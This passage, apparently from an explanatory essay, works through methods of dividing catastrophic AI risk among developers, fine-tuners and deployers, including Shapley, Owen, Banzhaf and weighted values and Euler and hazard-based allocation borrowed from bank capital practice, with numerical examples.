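Some parts can be negative. X and Y each account for 10 points alone, so the part belonging to the pair is −10, which corrects the double count. Each takes half of the correction and ends with 5. In the independent case, splitting the overlaps this way gives A 25.7 points, B 16.2 and C 7.7.

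This proof relies heavily on additivity, which Basteck and Huettner consider less compelling as a matter of fairness than the other three conditions. Additivity is reasonable when the measure is average harm. A regulator could then divide the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, add the results, and get the same shares as if it had divided the two together. Rescaling violates additivity. In the earlier example with the unrelated developer Z, rescaling assigned Z all 11 units of harm, whereas the Shapley value gives X, Y and Z 5, 5 and 1. The case for additivity is weaker when the measure is the probability of at least one catastrophe, because such probabilities overlap, as in the independent case.

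In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young derived the same rule without additivity. He kept the conditions of adding up and equal treatment, and replaced the other two with the single condition that an actor's share may depend only on what that actor adds to each group. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) proves this result by moving step by step through imaginary tables of risk, and the same method can be tried on the deployer's 2.5 points.

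The deployer adds nothing by itself, 1 point to the provider, nothing to the fine-tuner, and 7 points to the two together. In a second, hypothetical table, the provider creates 1 point with either of the other companies, all three create 8, and every other group creates none. The deployer adds the same amounts in this table, so Young's condition requires its share to be the same in both. In the second table, the deployer and the fine-tuner are interchangeable, so their shares are equal.

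Next, imagine a third table in which no company creates any risk alone, any two create 1 point and all three create 9. The companies are alike, so each gets 3 points. The provider adds the same amounts in the second and third tables (0 alone, 1 to either of the others and 8 to both), so it gets 3 points in the second table too. That leaves 5 of the 8 points for the fine-tuner and deployer, or 2.5 each. The deployer's share in the original supply chain must therefore be 2.5.

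Pintér proves that Young's conditions single out one rule for tables in which every actor adds something to every group, and notes that Shapley's do not. The independent case is such a table. A, B and C each change the risk of every group they join, so Shapley's condition about actors who leave the risk unchanged never applies, and equal division would satisfy his other three conditions.

Under Young's condition, if a fine-tuner's contribution to each group stays the same, its share must also stay the same, whether the rest of the industry creates 8 points of risk or 80. Basteck and Huettner think this may be too demanding when the total changes dramatically. They show that a weaker condition, which applies only when the total stays the same, also leads to the Shapley value when combined with a few other conditions.

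### Equal splits and unequal control

The 6 points that exist only when all three companies take part add 2 points to each company's share. This makes sense in one respect, since any of the three could have prevented that part of the risk by staying out. It makes less sense if the deployer could have removed the 6 points by installing a cheap filter, while the provider and fine-tuner could have done so only by closing down. The shares would not change, because the table of group risks would be the same.

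The numbers in the table show what happens when an actor is present or absent, but not what the actor knew, what precautions would have cost, or whether it broke a rule. This matters for a supply chain because the actor that knows the most about a danger may have little power over it. A base-model provider may understand its model's hazardous abilities better than anyone and still be unable to see what customers do with downloaded copies.

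One remedy is to treat an absent actor as one that takes reasonable care. A group's risk is then the risk when its members behave as they do now and everyone else takes reasonable care. Suppose the provider already takes reasonable care, the fine-tuner has removed safeguards, and the deployer has left out a filter. The risk is now 12 percent, and it would fall to zero if either the fine-tuner or the deployer took reasonable care. The provider behaves the same way whether it counts as present or absent, so its share is zero. The fine-tuner and the deployer each have a share of 6 percentage points.

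This version comes much closer to ordinary ideas of fault, but it divides only the risk that comes from failing to take care. If a risk of 2 percent would remain even when everybody took care, the shares would exclude those 2 points and sum to the other 10. Somebody would also have to define reasonable care for each role before calculating the shares.

### Who counts as one actor

Shapley shares depend on the list of actors, sometimes heavily. Suppose X releases a second model equivalent to its first, and an analyst counts each model as an actor. The risk is still 10 percent, but it is now split equally among three models, at 3.3 points each. X's total rises from 5 points to 6.7, and Y's falls from 5 to 3.3. With ten such models, X would have 9.1 points.

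The same thing happens when actors depend on one another. If a 12 percent risk requires three actors, each has 4 points. If two firms divide one of the three roles and the risk requires both, each of the four necessary actors has 3 points. The divided role's share rises from 4 points to 6, although the danger is the same. Similarly, when the essay on charities replaces "the Indian government" in its vaccination example with ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops from 250,000 vaccinated people to about 45,000.

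Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study this problem for payments in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They consider markets that pay suppliers according to how much their data improves a machine-learning model, where each extra dataset helps less than the one before. They find that a supplier can sometimes increase its total payment by copying its data and posing as two suppliers. With risk, the incentive is reversed because a larger share is a burden, so X would want to register its two models as one actor and Y would want them counted separately.

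Mergers can also change the shares. If the provider in the supply chain bought the fine-tuner, their combined share would fall from 9.5 points to 8.5, and the deployer's would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. A regulator who set obligations in proportion to Shapley shares would therefore give the provider and fine-tuner a small reason to merge.

Mergers don't always have this effect. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, give an example with four identical players. Applied to AI, one actor alone creates 1 point of risk, any two create 3, any three create 6 and all four create 9. Each actor's Shapley value is 2.25 points, but if two of them merge, their combined share rises from 4.5 to 4.67.

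They also prove that no rule can avoid this problem if the shares must add up to the total and can't depend on the actors' names. Under any such rule, actors can sometimes lower their combined share by merging or splitting. With the 12 percent risk, three necessary actors must have 4 points each and four must have 3 each, because they are all alike. Splitting one of the three roles between two actors therefore raises that role's total from 4 points to 6.

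One solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the total. The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, averages what an actor adds to every possible group, weighting each group equally. As Han and colleagues explain, when two players merge under this measure, their combined value equals the sum of their separate values. X's two models would get 2.5 points each, so X's side would stay at 5. But Y's share would drop to 2.5, and the shares would sum to only 7.5 of the 10 points. In the supply chain, the Banzhaf values are 5, 3.5 and 2, which leaves 1.5 of the 12 points unassigned.

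The list of actors can also extend beyond companies. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) describes using the Shapley value to separate AI developers' contributions to their models from those of others, including the public whose writing became training data. He concludes that AI companies plausibly deserve only a small part of their income. Dividing risk among the same contributors would assign part of it to everyone who ever posted text online. Few people would accept that, and the usual way to avoid it is to treat the public's contribution as part of the baseline, as the examples here do. A company that wants most of the credit for its model but little of the risk would have to explain why the public counts in dividing the risk but not in dividing the credit.

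### Shares and misreported risks

For many group risks, an analyst would depend on the companies' own figures. Basteck and Huettner examine how a group of players could profit by changing those figures, and show that the Shapley value resists one kind of manipulation.

Suppose the provider and fine-tuner agree to report that the base model creates all 5 points of their joint risk by itself. If the deployer still adds as much as before to every group, the provider's share rises to 7.5 points and the fine-tuner's falls to 2. Their total stays at 9.5, so the pair gains nothing. Basteck and Huettner prove that a group's total Shapley share never changes when the group only shifts risk among its own members. They also show that, with three or more actors, the Shapley value is the only rule that resists this and one other manipulation, makes the shares add up to the total risk, treats equal actors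 equally, and gives a zero share to actors who never change the risk.

The other manipulation is under-reporting. When players divide earnings, a group can't increase its share by reporting that it earns less on its own. This safeguard works poorly for risk, because companies want a smaller share of it. If the provider and fine-tuner report a joint risk of 3 percent instead of 5, and the other figures stay the same, their combined share falls from 9.5 points to 8.8 and the deployer's rises from 2.5 to 3.2. Companies could also move risk onto an outsider by exaggerating how dangerous its products are in combinations that nobody has tested. If the pair claimed that the deployer and the base model alone create a 5 percent risk instead of 2, the deployer's share would rise from 2.5 points to 3.

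### Fixed blocs and unequal weights

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, addresses splitting by grouping actors into blocs before dividing the risk. It averages only over orders in which the members of each bloc arrive consecutively. Each bloc's total then equals the Shapley share it would have as a single actor, and its members divide that total according to what they add.

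If X's two models form one bloc and Y forms another, X's share is 5 points however many equivalent models it releases. If the provider and fine-tuner in the supply chain belong to the same corporate group, the deployer can't arrive between them, so only four orders remain. The provider adds 1, 5, 2 and 12 points in those orders, an average of 5. The fine-tuner and deployer get 3.5 each.

This works well if the blocs are obvious, as with subsidiaries of one company, but it is harder to defend where an analyst has to choose them. In the example with one provider and nine fine-tuners, the provider gets 10.8 of the 12 points if each company is treated separately, and 6 if all nine fine-tuners are put into a bloc because they perform the same role. Both figures are calculated correctly, but grouping by role assumes that a role should carry a fixed share of the risk no matter how many companies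 compete in it, which is a policy decision.

Weighted Shapley values drop equal treatment instead. Each actor has a weight, and the method splits the risk that belongs to a combination in proportion to its members' weights. *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value* (Besner, 2018) describes these as a family of values, one for each set of weights, and the weights have to come from outside the calculation. A regulator who thought the fine-tuner had three times the provider's control, and the deployer twice the provider's, could use weights of 1 for the provider, 3 for the fine-tuner and 2 for the deployer. Their shares would become 3.3, 6 and 2.7 points respectively.

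Weights can have the opposite of their intended effect when actors are redundant. Suppose the regulator gives X a weight of 3 and Y a weight of 1 because X has been more careless. The part that belongs to the pair is −10, and X now takes three quarters of that, so X's share falls to 2.5 points and Y's rises to 7.5. A weight that increases an actor's share of a supply-chain risk reduces its share of a risk with redundant actors, so anyone who uses weights to represent control or carelessness needs to check the sign of each part first.

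Weights also don't reliably correct for splitting. If two firms divide one of three necessary roles, giving each firm half a weight brings the role's share back to 4 points. But if X's two equivalent models each get half a weight, X's combined share rises further, from 6.7 points to 8.3.

### The number of groups and sampling

An exact calculation requires the risk of every group. Counting the empty group, n actors form 2ⁿ groups, so each extra actor doubles the number of groups. The number of orders of arrival grows even faster, from 6 for three actors to about 3.6 million for ten and more than two billion billion for twenty. If evaluating one group means running a large simulation, twenty actors are too many.

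Sampling orders reduces the work. A computer draws a random order, adds the actors one at a time, and records how much the risk rises at each step. It does this for many orders and averages each actor's figures. One order of twenty actors requires calculating at most 20 group risks, so 1,000 orders require at most 20,000, under 2 percent of the full table. The estimated shares sum exactly to the total even after a single order, because each order's figures do, but individual shares can still be far off.

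In the supply chain, the provider's additions across the six orders range from 1 to 12, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true average of 5.5 by about half a point, and an average over 10,000 by about a twentieth of a point. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The essay on charities quotes a machine-learning textbook that gives no good rule of thumb for the number of samples but suggests that a standard probability bound could supply one. Such a bound is easy to apply to risk if no actor ever lowers the risk, because each addition then lies between zero and the total. When the total is 12 percent, about 1,060 random orders are enough to put one actor's share within half a percentage point of the exact value with at least 95 percent confidence. Getting all twenty actors' shares that close at once, with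 the same confidence, takes about 1,900. These numbers cover only sampling error, not any error in the group risks.

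## Euler allocation: how total risk responds to a small change in size

The with-and-without share and the Shapley value treat an actor as either present or absent, whereas most decisions involve smaller changes. A bank seldom considers closing its mortgage business, but it decides every year whether to lend a little more. Similarly, an AI developer that nobody intends to shut down may still want more customers. Euler allocation bases an actor's share on how the total risk responds to a small change in the actor's size. It is named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose theorem on scaling shows when the shares add up to the total risk.

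### One sum of capital for many business lines

A bank holds one sum of risk capital to cover losses from all its activities, including currency trades and home loans. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (Targino, Peters and Shevchenko, 2015) describes how a bank divides its capital for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, system failures and similar events. The international Basel banking rules sort a bank's activities into eight business lines and these events into seven types, which makes 56 combinations. The bank first calculates the total capital it needs, then allocates part of it to each combination.

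Banks care about this because capital is costly. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks hold more of it, and Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) explain in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* that banks then had to weigh each unit's expected profit against the capital it used. A desk that earns 2 million on 10 million of capital is a worse business than one that earns 1 million on 2 million.

The total comes from a risk measure, a rule for turning a range of possible losses into a single number. The most widely used is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example in 1 year out of 100. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss in, for example, the worst 2 percent of cases. Unlike value-at-risk, expected shortfall depends on how large the losses are in those worst cases.

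### Euler's theorem

A risk measure is homogeneous of degree one if scaling every exposure by the same positive factor scales the total risk by that factor. For example, doubling every exposure doubles the risk. If u is the list of the actors' sizes and r(u) is the total risk at those sizes, then r(t × u) = t × r(u) for every positive number t. Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely losses vary) all have this property when each actor's loss grows in proportion to its size.

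An actor's Euler share is its size multiplied by the rate at which total risk changes as that size changes slightly:

share of i = uᵢ × ∂r/∂uᵢ

It is convenient to give every actor a present size of 1, so that the share is just the rate of change.

To see why these shares add up, suppose that every actor grows by 1 percent. For such a small step, each actor's growth raises the total risk by about a hundredth of its Euler share, so the total rises by about a hundredth of the sum of the shares. But if the measure is homogeneous of degree one, the total rises by exactly 1 percent of itself. The sum of the shares must therefore equal the total. Calculus removes the "about": differentiating both sides of r(t × u) = t × r(u) with respect to t, and then setting t to 1, gives

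Σ uᵢ × ∂r/∂uᵢ = r(u)

This is Euler's theorem for degree one. Conversely, if a smooth risk measure's Euler shares add up to the total at every combination of sizes, the measure is homogeneous of degree one.

Suppose a bank has a trading business and a lending business whose profits vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 million and 4 million. Because the profits are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the bank's standard deviation is √(9 + 16), or 5 million. If trading grows by 1 percent, its standard deviation rises to 3.03 million and the bank's rises to about 5.018 million. The bank's increase of about 0.018 million is 1 percent of 1.8 million, which is trading's Euler share. The same calculation gives lending 3.2 million, and the two shares add up to 5 million. The with-and-without shares are 1 million and 2 million, which leaves 2 million unassigned.

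The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers combine risks with a similar square-root formula, adjusted for the correlations between them. De Angelis and Granito (2015) derive the resulting Euler shares in *Capital allocation and risk appetite under Solvency II framework*.

### Deciding which line to expand

Adding up is not the main reason that finance adopted these shares. Tasche's case for them, as the comparison with rescaled shares showed, is that they are the only ones a bank can safely set against profits. The reason they work is short enough to give in full. Let the bank's profit be M and its risk R, and let one line have a profit of m and an Euler share of s. If that line grows by a small fraction h, the bank's ratio of profit to risk becomes

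(M + h × m) / (R + h × s)

This exceeds M/R exactly when m/s does, so a line's return on its Euler share shows whether expanding it would help.

Shares calculated by other methods can mislead a bank about which business to expand. Suppose trading earns 3.5 million and lending 6.5 million, so the bank earns 10 million on a risk of 5 million, a ratio of 2. Rescaling the with-and-without shares to add up to 5 million gives trading a share of 1.67 million. Trading then earns 2.1 per unit of risk, above the bank's ratio of 2, so it looks worth expanding. With its Euler share of 1.8 million, trading earns only 1.94 per unit of risk, which suggests the opposite. The Euler share is right because if trading grew by a tenth, the bank would earn 10.35 million on a risk of about 5.19 million, and its ratio would drop to just under 2.

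The signal is reliable only for small steps. Lending earns 2.03 per unit of its Euler share, and growing it by 1 percent improves the bank's ratio slightly. But growing it by 10 percent lowers the ratio to below 2, because lending then makes up too much of the bank's risk.

In De Angelis and Granito's table for an anonymous insurer, eleven lines of business together earn an expected 9.5 percent on the capital charged to them. Medical expenses earns 14.7 percent on its share, and income protection loses 0.9 percent on a share two and a half times as large. Other things equal, the insurer should sell more medical expenses cover and less income protection. Profits alone are not enough to reach this conclusion, because the comparison also depends on how each line's losses coincide with those of the other ten.

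Tasche proves that the Euler shares give the right signal even when the risk measure is not homogeneous, but that they add up to the total risk only when the measure is homogeneous of degree one. He also cites one critic who argued that the method fits badly with the decentralised way large institutions manage risk, and others who argued that insurers do not need to allocate capital at all.

The first criticism is stronger for AI than for banks. A bank's head office can shrink trading and expand lending, but nobody decides how to divide the AI industry's growth between Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator that licensed each company's expansion could use Euler shares this way, but it would also need to measure each company's benefit to society, which is harder to measure than profit.

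### Expected shortfall over 100 years

Expected shortfall turns the rate of change into something easier to picture. Consider 100 equally likely years and two companies, A and B, which have no connection with the developers in the independent case. In 97 of the years neither causes any loss. The other three look like this:

| Year | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bad year | 100 | 0 | 100 |
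| Second bad year | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Third bad year | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The worst 2 percent of cases are the two years with total losses of 100 and 90, so the expected shortfall is 95. If A grows by 1 percent, the losses in those two years become 101 and 90.5, which average 95.75, an increase of 0.75. Dividing that increase by 1 percent gives A's Euler share, 75. If B grows by 1 percent instead, the average rises to 95.2, so B's share is 20. The shares add up to 95.

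These figures are also the companies' average losses in the two worst years. A lost 100 and 50, an average of 75, and B lost 0 and 40, an average of 20. The figures match because a small change in a company's size almost never alters which years are the worst. It only scales that company's losses in those years. An actor's share is therefore its average loss in the years that are worst for the system.

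B's worst year, when it lost 60, does not count towards its share because A lost nothing that year and the system coped. On its own, B would need a fund of 50, the average of its losses in its two worst years. Euler allocation is a sensible way to divide a fund that covers joint disasters, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous B is to the people harmed in the year it lost 60.

The shares can also jump. Suppose A gradually cuts back its activities. As A shrinks to 60 percent of its original size, its share falls smoothly from 75 to 45 and B's stays at 20. At that point the first and second bad years both have a loss of 60. If A shrinks any further, the second year replaces the first among the worst two. A's share immediately drops from 45 to 15 and B's rises from 20 to 50, although the total is still about 65 and B has not changed anything.

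Boonen (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Risk Capital Allocations With the Euler Rule*, studies this instability with simulated histories and finds that the shares are very sensitive to measurement error under value-at-risk. They are less sensitive under expected shortfall, but still more volatile than shares proportional to stand-alone risk. Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2022), in *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation*, show that part of the problem has no good solution. They look for a rule in which the risk of the whole portfolio determines the total, as it does under Euler allocation, and one line's share doesn't change because another line shrinks. The only rule with both properties divides risk by average loss. In the example, A's share would be 1.5 a year and B's would be 1, whichever years were worst. An average gives no extra weight to extreme years, which are the main concern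 with catastrophes.

The choice of risk measure can also matter more than the method of division. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent risks. Each has a 0.75 percent chance of a loss, which is 200 for one risk and 100 for the other. There is about a 1.5 percent chance of at least one loss, but only a 0.75 percent chance of a total loss above 100, so the 1-in-100 value-at-risk is 100. Making the larger loss slightly bigger does not change that figure, but making the smaller loss 1 percent bigger raises it by 1. Euler allocation therefore assigns the whole 100 to the smaller risk and nothing to the larger one.

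Holden points out that people can cheat under such a system. If the manager of the smaller risk arranged for its loss to be 201 instead of 100, the total charge would become 200 and fall entirely on the other risk. Expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent does not have this flaw. In the original example, it charges 150 to the larger risk and about 26 to the smaller. Holden nevertheless recommends dividing the total by the same measure used to set it, even if that measure is not expected shortfall. If a regulator sets the total by value-at-risk and the company divides it by expected shortfall, the shares may steer the company away from the mix of risks that earns the most on the capital it must hold.

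Estimating an average over rare years requires simulating many years. Targino and colleagues note that regulatory capital for operational risk uses a level of 99.9 percent. At that level, only 100 of 100,000 simulated years count towards an expected-shortfall share. Value-at-risk shares depend on the years in which the loss exactly equals one particular amount, and a simulation may never produce such a year. Targino and colleagues propose a sampling method that concentrates computation on the bad years.

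### Why a probability breaks the rule

Risk capital can double indefinitely but a probability cannot. In the independent case, developers A, B and C have chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk is 49.6 percent. Let each developer's chance grow in proportion to its size. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − 0.3a) × (1 − 0.2b) × (1 − 0.1c)

where a, b and c are the developers' sizes, all currently 1. If A grows by 1 percent, its chance rises to 30.3 percent and the total to 49.816 percent. That is a hundredth of 21.6 points, so A's rate of change is 21.6. The rates for B and C are 12.6 and 5.6, and the three sum to 39.8 points instead of 49.6.

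The Euler shares equal the with-and-without shares because total risk is linear in each developer's chance. Growing A by 1 percent raises total risk by exactly a hundredth of the amount that removing A would lower it.

The sum falls short because the measure is not homogeneous. If all three developers doubled in size, their chances would be 60, 40 and 20 percent and the total risk would be 80.8 percent. This is less than twice 49.6 percent because each developer can add less as the total approaches 100 percent. The developers could not double again, since A's chance would have to be 120 percent.

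### Adding hazards instead

The way round this is to find a quantity that adds across independent developers. Their chances of causing no catastrophe multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so define the hazard that goes with a probability p as

hazard = −ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A's hazard is 0.357, B's is 0.223 and C's is 0.105. They sum to 0.685, which is exactly the hazard that goes with the total risk of 49.6 percent. Hazards can also double without limit. If A ran the same danger twice, independently, its chance of causing a catastrophe would rise from 30 to 51 percent and its hazard would rise from 0.357 to 0.713.

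The last step is to divide the total risk in proportion to the hazards. A has 52.1 percent of the total hazard, so its share is 25.8 points. B's is 16.2 and C's is 7.6, and the three add up to 49.6.

Rescaling the shares to make them add up gives the same answer here as a general method, the Aumann-Shapley allocation. This method takes the rate of change used in Euler allocation and averages it as all exposures grow in proportion from zero to their present size. Scaringi and Bianchetti describe it as a version of the Shapley value for players who can take part by degrees. When a risk measure is homogeneous of degree one, each rate is the same at every scale, so the method reduces to Euler allocation. For other measures, the shares still add up to the total risk, because they divide the sum of all the small increases in risk between zero and the present size.

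Applied to the three developers, the method starts with all hazards at zero and raises them in step. When they reach a fraction t of their present level, the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.685t), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. A's rate of change at that point is 0.357 × e^(−0.685t). It begins at 35.7 points, when nobody else is creating any risk, and falls to 18.0 points at full size, when much of what A adds overlaps with the others. Its average over the whole path is

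0.357 × (1 − e^(−0.685)) / 0.685 = 0.258

For A, the average is 25.8 points. In general, it is the developer's fraction of the total hazard multiplied by the total risk, which is the proportional division.

If the hazards stay constant over the period, each share is also the probability that the developer causes the catastrophe first. A accounts for 52.1 percent of the total hazard at every moment, so whenever the first catastrophe occurs, there is a 52.1 percent chance that A caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is 49.6 percent, and 52.1 percent of that gives A a share of 25.8 percent. The with-and-without method assigned 98 worlds in 1,000 to nobody. Assigning each of those worlds to the developer that causes a catastrophe first gives about 42 to A, 36 to B and 20 to C.

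But this reading depends on timing. If all of A's danger came early in the period and all of B's and C's came late, A would come first in all 300 worlds where it causes a catastrophe, so its chance of being first would be 30 percent. Its share by the hazard method would still be 25.8 points, because that share depends only on each developer's total hazard over the period.

The repaired shares add up, but they can no longer be used to predict the effect of a small expansion. If A's hazard grew by a tenth, the total risk would rise by 1.8 percentage points, whereas a tenth of A's share is 2.6 points. Tasche's result rules out shares of a probability that have both properties. A regulator could avoid the choice by setting the industry's limit in terms of hazard, because the hazards of independent developers add up exactly and each one also gives the correct effect of a small expansion on the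 total hazard. A total hazard of 0.685 is harder to explain to the public than a 49.6 percent chance, although hazard and probability are nearly identical at the small risks that regulators usually deal with.

Taking logarithms does not help with redundancy. In the interchangeable case, X and Y each have a hazard of 0.105, and so does the pair together. If the risk depends only on whichever model is more widely available, it doubles when both companies double in size, but it has no single rate of change. The risk rises if X expands by 1 percent, but stays the same if X shrinks by 1 percent, because Y's model still meets the demand. Euler's theorem applies only to measures that are smooth as well as homogeneous, so it gives no answer here. The equal split of 5 points each has to come from the symmetry between the two companies.

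### What counts as size for an AI developer

A bank can measure the size of a trading position by the money invested in it, but other businesses have no such obvious unit. *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation* (Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich, 2016) makes this point about insurance. An insurer that doubles its motor business sells twice as many policies, rather than paying out twice as much on each accident, and some of the new customers' accidents fall in years when the old customers have few. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of total motor claims rises by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. Its rates of change with respect to proportional growth in each part of the business then add up to exactly half its value.

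The Aumann-Shapley allocation would make up the missing half, but Boonen and colleagues show that it can charge part of an insurer's business more than that part would need on its own, which gives the insurer a reason to split up. They propose calculating the Euler shares as if each line's losses scaled like an investment, and prove that, for risk measures such as expected shortfall, these shares never create that incentive. Insurers often apply the Euler rule because they mistakenly assume their losses scale this way, so the proof partly justifies their existing practice.

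For an AI developer, "twice as big" could mean at least three things, and each has a different effect on risk.

Doubling a developer's size could mean doubling its customers. If the danger comes from the few who would misuse the model, each new customer adds a small, separate chance of disaster, so the developer's hazard doubles. If the danger is a hidden flaw that every copy of the model shares, all the copies fail together or none do, so doubling the number of people who rely on the model doubles the damage from a catastrophe but doesn't change its probability. Doubling could also mean using twice as much computing power for training. More training can give a model abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the risk might hardly change at first and then rise steeply.

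The independent case gives different figures depending on the answer:

| What grows in proportion to size | Rates of change (A; B; C) | Sum | Averaged from zero size (A; B; C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing a catastrophe | 21.6; 12.6; 5.6 | 39.8 | 25.7; 16.2; 7.7 |
| Hazard | 18.0; 11.2; 5.3 | 34.5 | 25.8; 16.2; 7.6 |
| Damage done, with the chance fixed | 0; 0; 0 | 0 | none (no rate to average) |

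If size affects only the damage, as in the last row, a probability does not change with size, so the risk measure should be average harm or expected shortfall. Both double when the damage doubles, so ordinary Euler allocation works without modification.

The averaged shares in the first row are the Shapley values of the independent case. This holds whenever total risk is linear in each actor's size, as it is when size means the chance that the actor takes part. With size defined that way, the rates of change in the supply-chain case are 12 points for the provider, 10 for the fine-tuner and 7 for the deployer, and averaging gives the same 5.5, 4 and 2.5 as before. In the independent case, the first two rows differ by a tenth of a point after averaging, but the difference grows with the risks. For two independent developers with chances of 90 and 10 percent, the hazard method assigns 87.0 and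 4.0 points, while the Shapley value assigns 85.5 and 5.5.

When actors depend on one another, the unit used to measure size can greatly affect their shares, even at low risk. Suppose a base-model provider and a deployer together create a risk of 12 percent, and neither creates any alone. The risk is proportional to the deployer's number of users and to the square of the computing power the provider used for training. The rates of change, relative to a proportional increase in each company's size, are 12 points for the deployer and 24 for the provider, which add up to three times the total risk. Averaging these rates as both companies grow in proportion from zero to their actual size gives shares of 4 and 8 points. Now suppose the provider's size is instead measured by a capability score that rises with the square of its computing power. The companies and the total risk are the same, but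 the risk is now proportional to each company's size, so the shares become 6 points each.

Switching between proportional units, such as from chips to the cost of chips at a fixed price, would not have changed the shares. Only a switch to a unit that is not proportional to the old one can change them, and model capability has no natural scale. The provider would argue for the capability score, which lowers its share by 2 points, and the deployer would argue for computing power. A regulator would have to choose the unit before either company knew which one favoured it.

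## Why the methods disagree

The choice of unit explains only some of the disagreement between the methods. In the 100-year example, where companies A and B need a joint fund of 95, the losses, units and risk measure are the same for every method, but the with-and-without shares are 45 and 20, the Shapley values 60 and 35, and the Euler shares 75 and 20.

All these figures come from how fast total risk rises as an actor becomes more involved. In the with-and-without share and the Shapley value, an actor becomes more involved by becoming more likely to take part, but the two methods use the rate at different points. In Euler allocation, an actor becomes more involved by growing, which gives a different rate.

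### One slope, read at different points

Suppose each actor takes part with some probability, independently of the others. Let a, b and c be these probabilities for the three developers in the independent case. The risk, averaged over who turns up, is

f = 1 − (1 − 0.3a) × (1 − 0.2b) × (1 − 0.1c)

For any table of group risks, f is the average of v(S) over all groups S, weighted by the chance that exactly that group forms. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this function in 1972, five years before his method for blocs.

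Now let every actor take part with the same probability t, and consider how fast f rises as actor i's own probability rises. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula:

slope of i at t = Σ t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the groups S that don't contain i. The slope is therefore the average risk that i adds when each other actor is present with probability t.

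Developer A adds a catastrophe only in worlds where B and C cause none, so its slope is 0.3 × (1 − 0.2t) × (1 − 0.1t). At t = 0 nobody else is active, and the slope is A's stand-alone risk of 30 points. At t = 1 everybody else is certain to be active, and the slope is A's with-and-without share of 21.6 points. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of the slope over the whole range from 0 to 1. Since t averages 1/2 over that range and t² averages 1/3, multiplying out the brackets gives

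A: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3/2 + 0.02/3) = 0.257

B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.4/2 + 0.03/3) = 0.162

C: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5/2 + 0.06/3) = 0.077

These are the Shapley shares given earlier, and they add up to 49.6.

An average over t matches an average over orders of entry because t can be treated as an actor's arrival time. If each actor arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, every order is equally likely. An actor that arrives at time t finds each of the others already there with probability t, so the risk it adds is, on average, its slope at t. With three actors, (1 − t)² averages 1/3, t × (1 − t) averages 1/6 and t² averages 1/3, which are the weights in the Shapley formula.

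The Banzhaf value is the slope at t = 1/2. In the independent case it is very close to the Shapley value, and its shares sum to 49.45 points.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) covers how to divide a change in a quantity among the variables behind it. If the quantity is a weighted sum of the variables, each variable's part is its weight times its change. For other quantities, the slope at the final values can replace the weight only if the changes are small. A with-and-without share uses the final slope even though the change is the largest possible, with an actor's participation going from probability 0 to probability 1.

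### The sign of the error

When all the actors move together from t = 0 to t = 1, total risk rises from zero to its full amount, at a rate equal to the sum of the actors' slopes at each step. The actors' average slopes therefore add up to the total risk, but their slopes at t = 1 generally do not.

Under redundancy, the slopes fall as t rises. X's slope, 10 × (1 − t), falls from 10 points to zero and averages 5. If every actor adds less to larger groups, each with-and-without share is at most the Shapley value, which is at most the stand-alone risk. The with-and-without shares then sum to less than the total risk, and the stand-alone risks sum to more.

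When the actors' contributions are complements, the pattern reverses. The base-model provider's slope is 1 + 5t + 6t², which rises from 1 point to 12 and averages 5.5. The fine-tuner's slope is 4t + 6t², and the deployer's is t + 6t². All three slopes are steepest at the end, so the with-and-without shares added up to 29 points instead of 12.

The two errors can also cancel. With the base model and its nine interchangeable fine-tuners, removing the provider eliminates all 12 points, and removing any one fine-tuner eliminates none. The with-and-without shares therefore add up to 12, although they differ from the Shapley values.

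The methods agree when risk is additive, meaning that each actor contributes the same amount to every group. Every slope is then constant, so the point of measurement doesn't matter. Average harm is additive if each developer's expected damage doesn't depend on the others. With damage of 1 unit per catastrophe, A, B and C have shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under both the with-and-without method and the Shapley value. Euler allocation gives the same figures if each developer's expected harm grows in proportion to its size. Risk is also very nearly additive when the probabilities are small and independent, but not when they are small probabilities in a supply chain.

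### Changing size instead of participation

In the 100-year example, A alone needs a fund of 75 and B alone needs 50, but a pooled fund needs only 95, a saving of 30. The with-and-without method subtracts the whole saving from each company's stand-alone risk, so it counts the saving twice. The Shapley value gives each company 15 of the saving, while Euler allocation gives all 30 to B.

A gets none of the saving from pooling because its two worst years are also the system's two worst. Enlarging A therefore increases the fund as fast as it increases A's losses, as if B weren't there.

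Halving participation and halving size have different effects on risk. If A and B each take part independently with probability one half, the four equally likely outcomes have risks of 0, 75, 50 and 95, which average 55. If both certainly take part at half their size, every loss halves and the risk is 47.5. Risk is homogeneous of degree one in size but not in participation, so the final slopes add up to the total risk only for size.

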